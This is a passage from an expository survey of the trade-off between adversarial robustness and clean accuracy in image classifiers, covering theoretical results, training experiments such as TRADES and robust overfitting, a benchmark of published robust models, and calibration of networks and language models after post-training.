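But a sample can look well separated even when a conflict is unavoidable. If we draw 60,000 inputs from the weak-features distribution above, with 10,000 noisy features each, even the closest two inputs with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is over thirty times the 0.12 that the separation argument requires at $\varepsilon=0.06$. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on that distribution can exceed 19% robust accuracy, because the attacker only needs to cover the distance between the class averages, 0.06 per weak feature, and doesn't need to turn one sampled input into another. Measurements of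 separation therefore show that a perfect classifier exists for a fixed set of images, but not that one exists for new images.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually allow an attacker only changes that people cannot see, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. On that view, a classifier can be robust and quite accurate, but the last few points of accuracy may come from features that an attacker can reverse.

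A more recent theorem, in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), limits how far a robust classifier can be from the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible. The theorem uses the Hausdorff distance, roughly the furthest that either classifier's decision region extends from the other's. For two classes, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the adversarial budget, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier is regular enough.

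The result requires a family of classifiers flexible enough to follow complicated boundaries. It holds for both infinite and finite data. It is consistent with the striped example because a bound of this form describes a given Bayes classifier as the budget shrinks, whereas Zhang's stripes narrow along with the budget. A small geometric distance between the two boundaries does not guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy, which also depends on how many inputs lie between them.

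### Conflicts caused by too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues found that robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust and every training label is correct. They studied linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A version of their three-feature example shows how the conflict arises.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the features are normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1, 9 and 1. The learner sees one training example, (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Of the many sets of weights that fit it, the training rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1). An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it, which never changes the correct answer because $1+0-1=0$.

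To make the model robust, the researcher adds altered copies of the example, such as (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer of 1. The smallest weights that fit all the examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The attack no longer changes the model's predictions, but the average squared error on unaltered inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which was right before, is now off by 0.5. An error in the second weight adds nine times as much to the average squared error as an equal error in the first, because the second feature varies more.

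Robust self-training avoids the loss. The researcher trains an ordinary model and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. The final model has to resist the attack on all the inputs while staying as close as possible to those labels. In the example, resisting the attack requires the first two weights to sum to 1. Staying close to the ordinary model's predictions then favours a small second weight, because the second feature affects predictions most.

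| Training method | Learned weights | Squared error, no attack | Squared error, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| With altered examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with no label noise and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its error under attack equals its clean error. In neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, but at the usual perturbation size its clean accuracy stayed below that of ordinary training.

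More labelled data also removes the conflict. One more example, (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, lets the learner recover the true weights with or without altered copies. A larger model does not help in the same way, because the conflict comes from weights that the data leave undetermined, and a larger model may have more of them.

Experiments on the amount of data give mixed support. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could improve clean accuracy when data were scarce, and reduced it only with more data. Both findings could be right if the loss of accuracy first rises with more data and then falls. According to Raghunathan's team, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens in certain simple problems, with the loss falling to zero, provided that the attacker's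 changes are too small to alter the true answer. If the changes are large enough to alter it, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for two classes that each follow a normal distribution, robust learning can require on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, where $d$ is the number of numbers in each input. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) recounts this result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

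### Conflicts caused by too few parameters

A model can also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. A straight boundary might separate two classes but pass close to many inputs, while a curved one could stay far from all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a 2019 construction by Nakkiran in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, but outside the family of models available to the learner. More data does not remove this conflict, but a richer family of models can.

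Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived how many parameters a smooth model needs. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A small constant means that a small alteration can have only a small effect. For a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ training examples with $d$ features each, they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

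$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $p$ counts parameters, unlike in the weak-features example. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the true rule would, which means it has partly memorised the noise. It also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that any smooth function of them stays close to its average for nearly all inputs.

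In the proof, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ hardly varies over typical inputs, so its chance of fitting $n$ noisy labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so it is likely to contain one that fits only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the bound.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a model with 60,000 parameters, in principle enough to fit that many labels, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 28. It falls to 7 with sixteen times as many parameters and to 1 at about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke also construct smooth functions with about $nd$ parameters that fit the data, so the size the theorem requires is also roughly sufficient.

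More data raises the bound. Collecting sixteen times as many images for the network whose bound is 7 returns the bound to 28. Doubling both the data and the parameters leaves it unchanged. The law therefore predicts an advantage for models that are large relative to their training data, not for scale in general.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" also applies its law to real datasets, an exercise it calls "highly speculative". Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest, so the paper replaces $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. The estimated requirement for MNIST is then $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters, close to the sizes at which earlier experiments had produced robust networks. For ImageNet it is $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time. These figures depend on rough guesses about dimension and label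 noise. The law also concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images.

The constants in the bound further limit its practical use. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with a factor of 1/512. For MNIST with 60,000 parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then below 0.06, even with the other constants set to 1 and the logarithmic terms ignored, which is too low to rule out any useful classifier. The formula is better evidence of how the parameter requirement grows than of how many parameters a particular network needs. The growth rate seems to hold fairly widely, since the same paper extends the law to several other kinds of data and model. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* also derives versions without the isoperimetry assumption.

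The law also does not apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to memorise noise. It gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with ample parameters can still be fragile if nothing in its training favours a smooth solution.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes another way size could matter. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. The interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, while adversarial training reduced both. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier, but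 the robust versions appeared to have less of it.

If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network of a given size has room for fewer features and may lose accuracy. A larger network would have room for more features. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers could not test it by directly changing superposition in a real network.

### Which changes should leave the answer alone

The theorems so far mostly treat a model as robust if it keeps giving the original label after the input changes. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that this requirement may itself create the trade-off.

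Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for one image and 60% for a slightly altered version. Ordinary training rewards a model for reporting 90% and 60%. The usual robust error compares the model's answer on the altered image with the true probability for the original, so it rewards reporting 90% for both. But the altered image is also a possible input with its own neighbours, so the model ends up smoothing its probabilities over the whole area. Pang and colleagues point out that a model that reports the true probabilities everywhere is therefore generally not the most robust by this measure. Such a model is also perfectly calibrated, so adversarial training may worsen calibration as well as accuracy.

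Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's answer on the altered input $x'$ with the true probability for $x'$:

$$\text{usual: }\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\qquad\text{SCORE: }\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the true ones $p$. SCORE is zero when the two match, so the most accurate model is also the most robust under this measure. The classifier that follows the narrow stripes goes from 100% error under attack to none with SCORE.

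Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so Pang and colleagues used the usual error as a substitute for SCORE. They replaced KL with a distance $D$ and proved that SCORE and the usual error then differ by at most a constant $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. Reducing the usual error can therefore reduce SCORE, but only up to a point. In a small demonstration with $C\approx 0.12$, SCORE began to rise once training had reduced the usual error below that value.

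Changing the definition does not always protect the user. In the weak-features task, an attack of 0.06 typically produces an input for which the true odds favor the wrong class by more than three million to one. SCORE would reward the model for changing its answer. But if the input came from a photograph of a stop sign, the object in the road would still be a stop sign. SCORE is the better standard if the alteration changes what the input depicts, but if it changes only statistical clues, the danger doesn't show up in SCORE.

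Other definitions of robustness change the trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness, which lets a model fail on a small share of the permitted changes. This eases the trade-off considerably in the weak-features task. Random changes of up to 0.06 to each of 10,000 features nearly cancel out, so the classifier that averages the features keeps almost all of its 99.87% accuracy. The definition suits sensor noise better than a deliberate attacker, who can search for the few changes that cause errors. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives separate upper limits for clean accuracy, probabilistic robust accuracy and worst-case robust accuracy, so the highest achievable score also depends on the definition.

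Some researchers define robustness without reference to the true label, requiring only that the model's answer stay the same when the input is perturbed. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always picks the same class would then be perfectly robust, even though its accuracy could be as low as one divided by the number of classes.

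Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, traces some apparent contradictions in the literature to mixed definitions. Let $A$ be accuracy, $S$ the share of answers that stay the same after a perturbation, and $\tilde A$ accuracy on the perturbed inputs. For balanced data and a model that predicts each class equally often, Liu gives

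$$\tilde A=A(2S-1)+(1-S)$$

If 80% of answers stay the same under perturbation, raising $A$ from 80% to 90% raises $\tilde A$ from 68% to 74%. If only 40% stay the same, the same improvement lowers $\tilde A$ from 44% to 42%. With two classes, using the formula means assuming that a perturbation is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That may be reasonable for random noise, but not for an attacker, who would leave wrong answers alone.

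Researchers also use "robustness" to mean stable performance when a model moves to a new setting, such as a different hospital. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model improves its accuracy in one setting by using every useful correlation, while robustness requires it to ignore correlations that don't hold in other settings. Their argument resembles the weak-features example, but it concerns changes in the data and includes no theorem on attacks within a budget.

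### Which conflicts more data or size can ease

The *frontier* is the set of best achievable combinations of clean and robust accuracy for a given model size, dataset and training method. The theorems differ on whether adding data or parameters moves the frontier. The table uses the usual definition of robustness, which assumes the original label is still correct after the input is perturbed.

| Cause of the conflict | Source | Does more data ease it? | Does a larger model ease it? |
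|---|---|---|---|
| Useful features that an attacker can reverse | Tsipras and colleagues | No | No |
| Labels that change within the budget | Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
| Weights that the data leave undetermined | Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes | Not by itself |
| A family of models that is too simple | Nakkiran | No | Yes, if it is also more flexible |
| Smooth fitting of noisy labels | Bubeck and Sellke | No, it raises the size required | Yes, for a fixed amount of data |
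| Overlapping features inside the network | Gorton and Lewis | Unknown | Possibly |

The data distribution determines the conflicts in the top two rows. In the weak-features task with a budget of 0.06, no model of any size can have both 96% clean accuracy and more than 76% robust accuracy. The conflicts in the other rows come from a missing resource. We have reason to expect the frontier to move as developers add that resource only in these cases, which are also the only ones where data or parameters act like $T$ in the acquisition-allocation model.

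A real task can contain both kinds of conflict. A small network might start far below the limit set by the data, improve on both robustness and accuracy as it grows, and then stop at that limit. A frontier that moves with network size is evidence of a shortage at the sizes tested, but a fixed limit may still lie beyond them. If the frontier stays still, the network may have reached a fixed limit, or the developer may have increased data and parameters in proportion, in which case the law of robustness predicts no improvement.

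## Experiments on one model: robustness against accuracy

The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a real image classifier must lose to become robust. Researchers measure this by retraining one architecture with different settings.

### The TRADES curve

Zhang and colleagues did this with TRADES, in which a larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 photographs at ten values of $1/\lambda$. The budget was 0.031, close to 8/255, and they tested robustness with a 20-step PGD attack. The table gives eight of the ten results. Its last column shows the robust accuracy gained since the row above, divided by the clean accuracy lost.

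| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Every increase in the weight raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, so the rank correlation between the two is exactly −1. Later increases lowered clean accuracy more for each point of robust accuracy gained. The first increase raised robust accuracy by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two. The last raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points, which is about the size of the reported uncertainty, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2.

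Clean accuracy fell much less on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With a small convolutional network and a budget of 0.1, the same fiftyfold increase in weight raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the digits are easier to classify. The distance between classes does not seem to explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images from different classes are about seven times the budget apart in both datasets.

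The choice of attack can hide the trade-off. Zhang's team also trained a much larger network, WRN-34-10, with weights of 1 and 6, and tested both versions with several attacks at the same budget.

| Test | Accuracy at weight 1 | Accuracy at weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.03% | 81.24% |

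The greater weight raises robust accuracy by more than seven points under PGD, but makes the network look less robust under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack lowered accuracy by less than five points in both versions of the network, so accuracy under it mostly reflects clean accuracy. A researcher who used only this attack would see clean and robust accuracy fall together and find no trade-off.

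### Changing the perturbation budget

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 and other networks with different values of the training budget $\varepsilon$. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image would shift each value by about 2/255.

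Three architectures were tested for clean accuracy after ordinary training ($\varepsilon=0$) and after adversarial training with $\varepsilon=3$. The same networks were then retrained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial attacks, and their clean accuracy was measured again.

| Architecture | ImageNet, ε = 0 | ImageNet, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10 after ε = 0 | CIFAR-10 after ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73.66% | 56.78% | 96.08% | 97.27% |
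| D | 65.26% | 50.05% | 95.86% | 96.91% |
| F | 60.97% | 41.03% | 95.55% | 95.99% |

Adversarial training lowered these networks' clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15 to 20 points. Yet they were a better starting point for CIFAR-10, where architecture C made 30% fewer errors than the same architecture without adversarial training. The same increase in $\varepsilon$ therefore lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet and raised it on CIFAR-10. A trade-off measured on one dataset doesn't mean that the network has become worse at recognising images in general.

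The best budget $\varepsilon$ for this purpose was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but about ten times smaller for most of the other ten datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that fine detail is the reason. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences, which hurts when the classes differ only in small ways, and CIFAR images have little fine detail. To test this, they shrank the images in all the datasets to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The effect of $\varepsilon$ then looked almost the same as on CIFAR, though they do not regard this as conclusive.

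### Robust overfitting during one run

Robust accuracy can also fall during a single training run, with every setting fixed in advance. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

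The network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting them on new ones, an effect called robust overfitting. The same thing happened on other datasets.

| Dataset | Per-pixel budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
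| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

While robust accuracy falls, clean accuracy usually levels off or rises slightly, as it does in training without an attacker. Late checkpoints can therefore look like points on a trade-off curve, with slightly higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, although nobody has changed a setting.

Stopping training early largely avoids this loss of robustness. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, checked robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the best checkpoint. On a smaller network, this checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on the test images themselves. Common remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalising large weights left robust accuracy at 47% or less, and hiding a patch of each training image left it at 51.2%.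 Only extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%, and only when the two were combined.

Early stopping also changes how newer methods compare with older ones. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training came from when training stopped. Zhang's team had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, which seemed a large improvement. But with the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% once Rice and colleagues chose its best checkpoint. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

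### The loss in published robust models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, preprint, July 2026) estimates how much accuracy models lose when they are trained for robustness, using a much larger set of models. It covers all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture, then subtracted the ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate.

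| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

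The smallest gap occurs with a weak attacker. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each pixel value by just over 2/255.

These comparisons are less controlled than an experiment. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so a robust model and its baseline can also differ in training recipe and data. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR tracks with a per-pixel budget used additional data, which probably narrows the gap. For 94 of the 184 models with a baseline, Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one.

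The CIFAR-100 mean of −17.5 points is probably too large. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the accuracy the preprint gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A comparable ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If other models were compared with the same baseline, the mean exaggerates the loss, and the −14.0 from exact matches is a safer estimate, although it comes from only ten models.

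The preprint has other inconsistencies. According to one figure caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, yet the most robust one has 93.6%. Bunzel counts two robust models that exceed their baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, but elsewhere describes a third that does so by 0.17 points. Of the three, only the ImageNet model (0.39 points) has a baseline with exactly the same architecture. For the ImageNet baselines, Bunzel also preferred the original training recipes to later, improved ones, which favours the robust models.

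None of this changes the main result. Bunzel found that 89 of the 90 models with an exact match are less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The size and trend of the loss are less certain. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard. But newer entries often use newer architectures, so the rise does not show that the loss within any one architecture has shrunk.

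### Moving along a frontier and moving towards it

One version of a network *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of achievable versions that no other achievable version dominates. The trade-off occurs along this frontier, where gaining some of one accuracy means losing some of the other. A version below the frontier can improve one accuracy without reducing the other, as overfitted or badly trained networks often can. Choosing an earlier checkpoint to avoid robust overfitting is mostly an improvement of this kind.

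*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) shows both movements. The experiments fine-tuned ViT-B, an 85-million-parameter image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with three adversarial losses: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images.

With each loss, they tried three ways of updating the network. The first updates all the parameters. The second, a common technique called LoRA that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the parameters and trains small added matrices. The third, their own method, SAFT, updates fewer than 5% of the original parameters, using a short trial run to find the ones to which the adversarial loss is most sensitive.

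| Loss | Parameters updated | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Dominated by another row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | SAFT | 87.00% | 41.04% | No |
| TRADES | LoRA | 86.26% | 38.00% | Yes |
| TRADES | All | 86.24% | 41.38% | No |
| Plain | All | 85.04% | 41.16% | Yes |
| Plain | SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% | No |
| Plain | LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% | Yes |
| MART | All | 75.91% | 44.73% | No |
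| MART | SAFT | 70.68% | 40.50% | Yes |
| MART | LoRA | 66.66% | 38.00% | Yes |

With the plain loss, SAFT scores three points higher than LoRA on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with updating all parameters, SAFT gains less than half a point of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, a trade-off that isn't obviously worthwhile.

Across all nine versions, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is slightly positive, about +0.13. Among the four undominated versions, however, robust accuracy rises whenever clean accuracy falls, as it must by definition. Even within one architecture, a correlation can therefore fail to show a trade-off if some versions lie well below the frontier.

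Before adversarial training, the network had a clean accuracy of 96.3% and a robust accuracy of zero. SAFT with the plain loss lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected that freezing most of the network would protect what it had already learned. On two other architectures, SAFT did worse on both measures than updating all parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

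A method from the previous year, by Wang and Liu (2025), more often improves both accuracies. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* measures how far an attack shifts the scores that a network assigns to the classes. In an ordinary network, the scores shift more on images where the attack succeeds than on images where it fails, but in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 they shifted less. Wang and Liu infer that training had already made the network's scores very stable on the images it got wrong, and that the problem was a decision boundary too close to those images.

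Their remedy is to let the scores change, but evenly. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, the training program also feeds the network the image halfway between them, $x_h$. An extra term in the loss then encourages the class scores $z$ to change as much over one half of the path as over the other:

$$z(x_h)-z(x)\approx z(x')-z(x_h)$$

Wang and Liu added this term to four existing training methods for ResNet-18 and averaged three runs of each. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 82.92% to 83.20% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. Clean accuracy rose most with the Consistency-AT method on Tiny-ImageNet, from 46.54% to 49.74%, while robust accuracy rose from 17.60% to 18.84%.

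Clean and robust accuracy both rose in 20 of the 24 combinations of method, dataset and type of budget. The exceptions include MART on CIFAR-10, which lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gained only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Some of the other changes are only a few tenths of a point, small enough for chance to matter.

Wang and Liu's improved network reached 83.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the 93.02% that VanillaBench lists for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Their method seems to have reduced the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness, but not eliminated it.

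Whether a method counts as an improvement can depend on what it is compared with. Wang and Liu also combined their term with ReBAT, an existing method that counters robust overfitting, and trained a slightly different 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| ReBAT with the new term | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | 63.07 |
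| KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 |

Adding the new term to ReBAT improves both clean and robust accuracy. But compared with KD+SWA, an older method that smooths the network's outputs and averages its weights over time, the combination has 1.4 points less clean accuracy and 1.2 points more robust accuracy. KD+SWA has the higher simple average, while the combination has the higher harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance between the two. The ranking therefore depends on how much a user values each accuracy, which is why Bunzel declines to combine them into a single score.

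Higher robustness and accuracy also do not prove that a new method has pushed the frontier outwards. The old method may have been below its own frontier because it was trained with a poor setting or for too long, as Rice and colleagues found when they revisited TRADES. A stronger test would vary the robustness weight or budget for both methods and compare the resulting curves.

### Why one curve cannot predict a larger model

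Only the robustness weight changed between runs, so the TRADES curve is good evidence of how much accuracy an engineer would lose by training ResNet-18 to be more robust on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence about other networks. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 15.2 points in one architecture and 19.9 in another.

The curve also can't predict the effect of enlarging the network instead of changing its training. At a weight of 1, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 87.0% and a robust accuracy of 44.7%, while the larger WRN-34-10 reached 88.6% and 49.1% against the same attack at the same budget. Along the ResNet-18 curve, more robustness comes with less clean accuracy. Interpolating between two of its points suggests that ResNet-18 would have to drop to a clean accuracy of about 84.3% to reach a robust accuracy of 49.1%.

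## Experiments on one model: calibration, refusal and reasoning

Engineers also adjust finished models to make their confidence match their accuracy, or to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones or reasoning less well. Some of these adjustments worsen a model's other qualities as much as adversarial training does, while others barely affect them.

### Temperature scaling

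A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to each of them and dividing by the total. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, first divided every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature. The network's confidence in its chosen class is then

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

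Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by $T=1$ leaves the network unchanged and gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Dividing by $T=2$ gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the network is right about two-thirds of the time on images like this one, the gap between confidence and accuracy drops from 20 points to almost zero. Calibration improves without changing accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so the answer is still "cat".

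A researcher keeps the weights fixed and chooses the $T$ that minimises the log loss on held-out data. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class.

| Dataset and network | Expected calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
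| Reuters news, DAN-3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters network was already well calibrated. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix raised calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, because it had too many parameters to fit on a small held-out set. Methods that sort predictions into bins improved calibration on most datasets but tended to change the predicted class, which lowered accuracy.

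A single temperature raises or lowers a network's confidence about everything, so it cannot correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. It is also chosen using held-out inputs, so it may not suit future inputs that differ from them.

Before any such correction, accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on test images got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The researchers also found that calibration kept improving as they raised weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

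An engineer can make a ResNet well calibrated without giving up accuracy by picking the weight decay that gives the best accuracy and then fitting the temperature $T$. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration appears in the raw probabilities, before $T$ is fitted.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers of language models first train a *base model* to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which usually includes learning from example answers and from people's ratings of the model's own answers.

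OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities generally matched how often it was right, but post-training made the match significantly worse. Post-training left average accuracy unchanged on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, but it greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

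*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage to find which stage of post-training harms calibration. The first is the base model, Mistral-7B. The second is a version fine-tuned on example answers, and the third is the second after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

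The paper attributes the difference to the loss used in training. The first two stages use the log loss, which is *proper*, meaning that its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The DPO loss is not proper. With only three models, and with DPO applied last, the comparison alone cannot rule out an effect of the extra training.

The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The paper also identifies how developers score models as a cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's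 score but never lower it.

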